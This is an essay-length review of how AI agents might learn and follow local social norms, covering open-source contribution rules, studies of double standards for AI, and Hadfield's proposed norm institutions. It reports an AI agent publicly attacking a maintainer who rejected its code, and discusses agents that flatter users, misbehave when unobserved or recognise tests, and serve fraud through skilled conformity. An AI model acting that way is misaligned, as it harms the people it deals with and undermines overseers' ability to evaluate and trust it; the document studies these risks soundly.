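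The three levels are based on what the classifiers predicted, not on what moderators did with the same comment in different forums. The classifiers were only moderately accurate, averaging 71.4% on a measure that counts both missed removals and false alarms. They also could not learn a norm that nobody had broken, such as a ban on spoilers in a forum where no one had posted any.

### A task meant for beginners

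Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Willison (2026) recounts that Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, turned it down after seeing that an AI agent had written it.

The agent had complied with the wording of the label, since it was new and the task was easy, but maintainers use such tasks to bring people into the community. Shambaugh told the agent that speed was only one of the project's goals, and that the project's norms dated from a time, a few weeks earlier, when all contributors were human. According to a magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, he was applying a policy that required human contribution, so the agent may have broken an explicit rule as well as a custom.

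The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice. In *WTF*, Mossdorf identifies the agent as a persona called "MJ Rathbun". It had been sanctioned immediately and told why, unlike most newcomers, and it then sanctioned the person who had enforced the rule. In *Punish and Voice*, groups cooperated most when members could explain as well as punish, but those members were people with a shared interest in the common pool. One agent's behaviour can't show how agents in general respond to rejection, and its owner's instructions may have shaped the post.

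### The rules that communities then wrote

Other projects struggled more with the number of contributions than with any single one. *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* (Chiang, 2026), a column on how open-source projects are restricting outside contributions, gives the example of curl, a tool for transferring data. From 2019, curl paid people who reported security flaws, and in the early years more than 15% of reports were real. From 2025 the share was under 5%, which curl's author blamed on a flood of AI-generated reports. The project stopped paying in January 2026 to remove an incentive to invent flaws. Anyone can still propose code changes, because each change must pass 200 automatic checks before a person looks at it.

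A maintainer of Home Assistant, a home automation program, attributes the flood of contributions to a drop in the effort required. Contributors used to have to read the code, write a change, test it and describe it, which kept many people out. Iannaccone saw the strict rules of religious groups as a similar barrier to entry. AI has greatly reduced the effort of contributing, so a submission now reveals little about the contributor.

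In 2026, GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, gave maintainers new ways to limit outsiders. Maintainers can accept changes only from approved members, let only those members report problems, and cap how many proposals one person has open. Since October, they can also exempt people from the cap if their accounts are old enough or they have had enough changes accepted.

Many projects also wrote rules about AI. According to Chiang, the website Open Source Says No listed 221 large or widely used projects by 20 November. Of these, 24 banned AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accepted them on conditions such as disclosure or human review. The bans differ in scope. The first three in the table come from that website, and the last comes from *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026).

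| Project | What it refuses |
|---|---|
| Immich | Code changes generated by a language model |
| Meilisearch | AI-generated material from outsiders, including comments |
| stb | AI-generated code and documentation, and bug reports that AI has reviewed |
| Flue and tldraw | All code changes from outsiders |

The maintainers of Flue and tldraw turn outsiders away partly because most proposals now come from AI, and the maintainers prefer to use their own agents. They don't object to AI itself, so an agent that concluded from its rejections that "this community dislikes AI" would be wrong.

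An agent could read and follow any of these rules, but none of these sources measures how many agents do. Chiang also doubts that the restrictions make projects more secure, because the best-known recent attacks came through accounts the projects already trusted.

The new rules can shut out people too. In October 2026 the moderators of Reddit's r/opensource forum banned AI projects (Zorz, 2026, *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*). They also set requirements for a project's age, number of contributors, existing audience and its creator's English. Someone who had maintained useful software alone for years could fail these requirements, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*. After complaints, the moderators promised to reconsider. These communities rewrote their rules because of the newcomers, whereas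 in NormGym and the debate group the rules stay the same when a newcomer arrives.

### Judging a machine by other standards

Michigan Public (2024) describes a passenger, Dan Avedikian, whose Waymo signalled left and then did not turn. He said he did the same all the time, but expected a robot to be perfect.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* tested for such double standards on a larger scale. In its first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain used Krupka and Weber's method to rate how appropriate it was for one person to divide £10 with another in each of eleven ways. Half of them read that the first person had handed the decision to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But eight of the eleven splits got lower ratings when the model chose, including the equal split, whose rating fell by 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. An equal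 split favours nobody, so some participants may have objected to the delegation itself. Such an objection can't fully explain the lower ratings, because ratings did not differ significantly when the model gave away £8 or more.

The second experiment asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it is to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They thought it about as appropriate for a model to reject a person's offer as for another person to reject it. They thought it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half when it came from a model than when it came from a person, but this was not true of stingy offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people do not want a model to be too generous at the expense of the person it acts for.

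The result for rejections suggests that people might tolerate a care robot that objected to slippers at lunch. But in the game the model enforced fairness for one person, at that person's expense, whereas the robot would be speaking for everyone in the dining room. Ratings may also predict behavior poorly. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which players rejected low offers more often when they came from an AI, and high offers less often.

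Both samples came from rich Western countries, and dividing money is very different from driving. None of the accounts of Waymo includes a comparable survey, so they don't show whether San Franciscans who roll through stop signs think a driverless car should do so too.

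## Proposals for agents that track local norms, and objections to them

Waymo's engineers changed the software when its cars drove too politely for San Francisco, but no single change would work for an assistant used in two places with opposite rules. An AI assistant might work for a newspaper in the morning and an accounting firm in the afternoon, neither of which has written down its rule for correcting mistakes. The journalists post a colleague's mistake in the shared channel and see a private message as a cover-up. The accountants raise mistakes privately and see a public correction as an insult.

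### Why values fixed in training leave gaps

Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, describes two common ways of giving a model values. Developers can ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind those people prefer, or train it on a written document, often called a constitution. Hadfield thinks both are the wrong starting point, because people's judgements about conduct come from the groups they belong to, which keep revising those judgements.

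Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell build a research agenda on this idea in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They start from the fact that instructions are always incomplete, and that among people, norms and laws fill the gaps. A worker paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that appears in the path, because the worker imagines what the employer and others would say, whereas a robot rewarded only for boxes would knock the vase over.

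But norms and laws are incomplete too. They are general and sometimes conflict, so nobody can know in advance how a community will judge every new case. In the essay's example, an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer. An elected official urges it to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election, and another supplier's salesperson sends emails that insult a racial group. Communities that weigh free speech and civility differently could judge the emails differently, so a developer can't decide for all of them how to judge the emails.

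A member of Hadfield's audience objected that people carry a model of their group's rules in their heads, which preference training could extract. Hadfield agreed, but replied that the rules change, as they did for wearing masks during the pandemic, so an agent has to keep watching. The rules also differ between groups. An assistant trained on journalists' preferences would correct people publicly, even among accountants who would find that insulting.

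### What the agent would have to do

The essay describes a community by a classification C, which labels each action in each situation as permissible or not, a sanctioning scheme σ, which gives the probabilities of members' responses to a breach, and a joint policy π\*, which describes how everyone behaves. The three form an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing their own conduct alone. The agent does not know which combination

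θ = (C, σ, π\*)

it has joined. It assigns probabilities to the possibilities and revises them as people react. Its reward includes both material payoffs and expected sanctions, and its uncertainty is part of the problem it solves, so it can work out when learning a rule is worth the trouble. The technical name for this is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

The agent is ε-competent if, across a range of communities, it does at most ε worse than an agent that knew the rules from the start. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to join either kind of workplace, and that it loses 10 points for its first wrong correction, which teaches it the rule. If it can only guess, it loses 5 points on average. If it can ask somebody for a penalty of 1 point, it loses only that point. No agent can bring ε down to zero where breaking a rule is the only way to learn it.

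The essay lists five capabilities that such an agent needs.

| Capability | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Detecting and attributing feedback | Notice that an accountant has stopped replying, and trace this to a public correction |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Predict how accountants would react to a correction in a small meeting |
| Meta-learning | Learn across workplaces what disapproval usually looks like |
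| Seeking information | Find out who can settle a doubtful case, and ask them |
| Alignment with the person it acts for | Warn a journalist that a public correction will offend the accountants |

The modules that Wynn and colleagues added copied members' quirks along with the real rule. To combine the first two, they suggest that an agent could check whether a message would still have drawn a sanction without a particular feature.

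An agent with all five capabilities could still misbehave when nobody would catch it. The essay therefore distinguishes competence from compliance. It measures compliance by "sanction regret", the number of punishable actions the agent commits beyond those in the equilibrium, with later actions discounted. If the assistant posts ten public corrections in an old channel that the accountants no longer read, it receives no sanctions, so its competence is unaffected, but its sanction regret is ten before discounting. The measure is inspired by Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who judges whether conduct deserves blame, even if nobody actually blames it.

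Sanction regret is harder to measure than to define, because an evaluator would have to know how the accountants classify acts they never saw, and records of their reactions can't show that.

### Institutions that machines can consult

The essay proposes institutions that would state a community's classification in a form that agents can use. Some would be adapted from existing ones. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, could also certify that an agent meets some standard of conduct. They are not designed for this today, and other software would have to confirm that the running agent is the one they certified. Reputation networks could link an agent to its record. Online platforms already recognise known images of child abuse by comparing digital fingerprints with a registry, and a tutoring agent could use a similar registry to check which materials parents and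 teachers have approved.

The main new proposal is a Model Specification Institution. A community, rather than AI developers, would choose the institution's members by its own procedures, as courts choose juries. The members would write and maintain a document setting out the community's standards. They would also produce labelled examples and a reward model that scores conduct, both for use in training. An agent that met a doubtful case while working could send it to an online service, which would return a human jury's verdict or a prediction of that verdict. The institution would regularly check its predictions against the verdicts of real juries.

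A voluntary retailers' association, for example, could commit its members' agents to resisting political pressure when they choose suppliers. From the document alone, an agent would know to ignore an official who wants to punish an opponent. The document might not settle how to handle a request to drop a supplier accused of unfair labour practices, so the agent would ask the service.

This could work well for a profession or an industry. The accountants' professional body, for example, might use it for rules about client money. But ten accountants are unlikely to convene a jury to decide how to point out a typing error. In small workplaces, agents would still have to learn such unwritten rules by watching and asking, a skill that models lacked in the tests with hidden rules. The essay presents a design but no experiment showing that these institutions would improve agents' conduct.

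### Keeping general principles fixed

Developers could reply that general principles are more flexible than Hadfield suggests. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models, which says that rigid rules can lead to poor outcomes and that judgement can adapt to new situations. A principle such as "correct people considerately" applies in both workplaces, and the assistant could judge from context what it requires. Each firm could also state its rule in the assistant's instructions, and models handled reversed house rules well in the LUDIUS test. Outsiders can inspect written principles, and a badly run workplace can't easily replace them.

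Much of the disagreement is about who decides doubtful cases. Hadfield argues that courts have to determine what phrases such as "due process" mean, and nobody does this for "considerately". An assistant with fixed principles uses judgement that its developer trained, whereas the essay argues that the community should make the final decision. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds that plain text doesn't give values enough structure for a machine to reason reliably about new cases. Its example is an AI moderator that enforces a ban on slurs even when members of a minority use one they have reclaimed.

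### Reasoning about what people would agree to

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent should aim for what the affected people would agree to if they bargained fairly and were well informed. Real negotiation is usually too slow, so the agent would use faster substitutes. It could simulate the negotiation, estimate what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply an existing rule, which Levine and colleagues treat as the stored result of earlier bargaining.

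One way they score an arrangement is to multiply the gains that it brings to each person, compared with having no agreement:

mutual benefit = Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

The agent picks the method whose expected benefits most outweigh its drawbacks. In an invented case at the accounting firm, the two parties are an accountant who has made a mistake and the rest of the team.

| Situation | Private correction | Public correction |
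|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| Wrong figures go to a client in five minutes, and the accountant is not answering | 1 × 1 = 1 | 5 × 5 = 25 |

For the ordinary mistake, adding the gains favours a public correction, by 7 to 6, but multiplying them favours a private one, which splits the gains more evenly. If simulating the negotiation takes 2 off the score, the assistant nets 9 by following the rule of correcting privately and 7 by simulating. In the urgent case, simulating is worth 23 and following the rule only 1. The assistant has to choose a method before it knows these results, so it must rely on clues such as high stakes or unusual circumstances.

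Levine and colleagues tested whether prompts could get models to reason in these ways, using 240 situations that an AI agent might face. In the hard half, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone affected. In one situation, the agent had to decide whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, could not be reached. Models that applied rules gave short answers and did poorly on the hard cases. Models that simulated bargaining were almost always right but wrote the most. Models that first chose a method fell in between, and the smallest model benefited most from this prompt.

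However, the researchers wrote the cases themselves and used the contractualist solution as the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that models can apply the method, but not that the people affected would accept the results. The owner of the file, for example, might well be angry that an assistant had imagined her consent.

Imagined agreement can also conflict with actual practice. At the newspaper, the same calculation might favour private corrections, which the journalists see as cover-ups. Levine and colleagues would reduce this risk by starting from a community's explicit rules and collecting its local norms, but the assistant would still have to discover the unwritten norms. Contractualist reasoning seems better suited to interpreting a known norm, or making an exception to it, than to discovering one. *Full-Stack Alignment* similarly proposes using Oldenburg and Tan's kind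 of learning to identify norms and contractualist reasoning to adapt them.

### When two communities share a channel

An assistant could handle moving between workplaces each day by keeping separate notes on each. It would have more trouble if the firm began to audit the newspaper and both used the same channel, because two opposite rules would then apply to an accountant's mistake.

When groups have conflicting norms, a workable compromise may not exist. Tomašev and colleagues describe a version of their model in which a person who belongs to several groups feels a weighted pull from each. If one group favors public correction (+1) and another favors private correction (−1), someone who belongs equally to both ends up at 0, and a half-public correction could annoy everyone. Voting has a similar weakness. Coggins and Steinert (2023) point out in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*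 that if 51% of people choose a robot's norms, the other 49% get a robot that they think behaves badly.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay replies that societies also have institutions that decide which group's rules apply where. In the United States, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly, but may not abuse children or break federal anti-discrimination law. The assistant should likewise look for a higher rule, perhaps in the audit contract, and ask both sides if it finds none. If it had to act at once, it could message the accountant privately and post the correction after giving her a chance to reply, which both groups might accept. None of these proposals resolves conflicts between groups that recognise no common authority and cannot accept any compromise.

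### Unjust norms and norms that people privately reject

Norms can also be unfair. Suppose the accountants correct partners privately but junior staff in front of everyone. A compliant assistant would do the same. If the firm would punish anyone who treated the juniors better, the assistant would raise its sanction regret by treating them better. Coggins and Steinert use racial segregation to show that a norm can have wide support and still be deeply wrong.

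The essay answers that a democracy's overarching institutions should reflect people's equal worth and can overrule smaller groups. That helps with illegal discrimination, but few laws forbid petty humiliation. When asked whether agents should be allowed to change norms, Hadfield replied that people should decide this through their institutions.

Contractualist reasoning would include the juniors in the imagined negotiation. If they gain nothing from a rule, the product of everyone's gains is zero, however much the partners gain. But the formula compares their position with having no agreement, and a junior who would otherwise be unemployed gains from almost any job, so a rule that treats juniors badly could still score well. A simpler option in this case may be for the assistant to correct everyone privately. The partners would have no complaint about their own treatment, and might not mind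 the assistant being polite to the juniors.

The private rule might also survive only because the accountants misjudge one another's views, as the residents did with the quiz show. Coggins and Steinert warn that a machine that adopts such a norm makes it look more popular than it is and makes dissenters feel more alone. They recommend involving users in the design, for example with focus groups that ask whether people truly support a norm. People who hide their views from colleagues may also hide them in a focus group, so an anonymous survey seems safer. The assistant could run the survey, but the staff should first agree that they want to see the results, because these might lead them to drop the rule.

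### Norms that change, and assistants that slow or shift them

An accountant who starts posting corrections publicly may be breaking a norm or starting a new one. Coggins and Steinert note that office workers who dressed like Steve Jobs twenty years ago would have looked like rule-breakers, and only hindsight shows that they were early. An assistant that updates slowly would prolong an old norm, while one that updates quickly would copy isolated breaches.

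Tomašev and colleagues study how assistants might hold back their users. In their model, a person's values move towards whatever suits the surroundings, at a rate w. The assistant keeps a running picture of those values, which it updates at a rate λ, and pulls the person back towards that picture with strength α. If the surroundings change steadily at speed v, the person ends up behind them by

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

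With the model's default settings (v = 0.002, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 0.04 if the assistant has no influence and doubles to 0.08 at the default influence of α = 0.1. An assistant that updated five times as fast would reduce the lag to 0.048. In a simulation of a sudden, extreme change, people with a strongly influential assistant remained stuck in their old values and kept using the assistant because it still agreed with them.

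A version with two groups resembles the two workplaces. One group does best at +1 and the other at −1, while a developer trains every assistant towards fixed values at 0. If the groups have no contact and the developer's pull is as strong as that of each group's surroundings, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. In the workplaces, the journalists would become less committed to public correction and the accountants less committed to privacy.

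These results follow from the assumption that assistants influence their users' values. The study has no human data of its own, but it cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views. The proposed remedy is to weaken the assistant's influence while a person is adjusting. To do this, designers would need to estimate how far the person's values are from what the surroundings require, which is much of what the assistant was supposed to learn.

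The model also assumes that people do well to follow the norms around them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that it cannot distinguish good changes from harmful ones, such as the loss of human rights protections, and that when a change is harmful, an assistant that holds people to older values could protect them. If a new manager encouraged the accountants to hide mistakes from clients, it would help if the assistant were slow to adapt.

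Assistants can also create norms. Coggins and Steinert cite a 2019 YouGov survey in which more than half of voice assistant users said they were rude to their assistants, and researchers who found that long-term users can pick up speech habits that sound rude to people. Coggins and Steinert suggest updating a robot's norms regularly, but updates alone would not solve this problem. If months of giving orders to the assistant made the accountants curt with each other, the assistant would learn that curtness was the local custom. Its designers could compare current behaviour with a record from before it arrived, but they would still have to ask the accountants which they preferred.

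### Whether an assistant should enforce norms

In 2025 Hadfield asked whether agents should boycott a company that discriminates in hiring, but left the question open. According to the 2026 essay, agents will need to take part in punishment, because people will have less reason to obey laws and norms if they deal mostly with machines that ignore violations.

A hypothetical printer supplies ten firms and can gain 6 by ignoring a court order to pay a debt. Each firm that stops buying in response costs the printer 1. If all ten would stop, the printer would lose 10, so it pays the debt. If five of the firms use purchasing assistants that choose suppliers only on price and quality, those five keep buying. The printer then loses only 5 by ignoring the court, for a net gain of 1.

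Refusing to deal with someone who defies a court is very different from scolding an accountant in the shared channel. An agent that chooses its own sanctions can choose badly, as one did when it publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh for rejecting its code. If many firms use copies of one program, the same mistake could also shut a person out of all of them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that groups of agents which sanction one another without oversight may entrench norms and exclude those who don't conform. A cautious policy would let an assistant refuse to deal with someone only after a recognised human institution had ruled against them, and would require it to give the reason and name a person who could hear an appeal.

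Another member of Hadfield's audience worried that institutions would come to depend less on people. Hadfield replied that agents can be aligned with institutions without voting or sitting on juries, but conceded that the growing rights of corporations are a worrying precedent. This reply addresses who makes the rules but not who enforces them. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, an institution without police needs the support of the people who punish on its behalf, so those people have some power over it. Agents that reliably enforced its decisions would take that power away. The agents could refuse to enforce a rule once people had stopped enforcing it, but that safeguard would fail if most of the enforcers they observed were other agents.

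Silly rules raise a smaller version of the same issue. If the accountants begin every message with "Good day", the assistant can do so too with almost no effort. But like the care robot's objection to slippers, its greetings would show only how it was programmed, so the accountants couldn't use them to tell whether their colleagues still enforce the rules. If assistants wrote four out of five messages, the accountants would need five times as long to gather the same evidence about one another.

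In the 2018 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, silly rules did not help stable groups, so the model does not fully support the claim by Wynn and colleagues that such rules are essential to the stability of a normative system. Losing silly rules would probably matter most in a firm where many of the staff are new.

### Skilled conformity as a disguise

Wynn and colleagues also warn that agents skilled at adopting unstated conventions could make deception and manipulation easier. A fraudster's agent that had studied the accounting firm would open with "Good day", privately point out a "mistake" in an invoice and ask for payment to a new account. The firm's rule of pointing out mistakes privately would help the fraudster, because no colleague would see the message. At the newspaper, a private correction would look suspicious.

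Manners are useful evidence about a stranger only while they are hard to fake. The village hats in the earlier market example would stop helping traders if an agent could wear any of them.

An assistant can mislead its own user as well, by seeming to agree more than it does. Tomašev and colleagues give the probability that a person uses an assistant as

P = exp(−γ × (1 − s) × d²)

where d is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's picture of them, γ is the person's sensitivity to that distance, and s is how far flattery hides it. With γ at its default of 5 and d at 0.5, the person uses an honest assistant 29% of the time. If flattery hides 80% of the effect, this rises to 78%, although the assistant understands the person no better.

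Wynn and colleagues call for transparency and human oversight. The certificates and reputation records proposed in the essay would let people check an agent's identity and history instead of trusting its manners, but in 2025 Hadfield said that the systems needed to register and trace agents did not yet exist. Evaluators could also test an agent in situations where breaking a norm seems likely to go unnoticed, though a capable deceiver might recognise the test. The accounting firm can already require a phone call to a known number before anyone changes a client's payment details, even if the request is polite.
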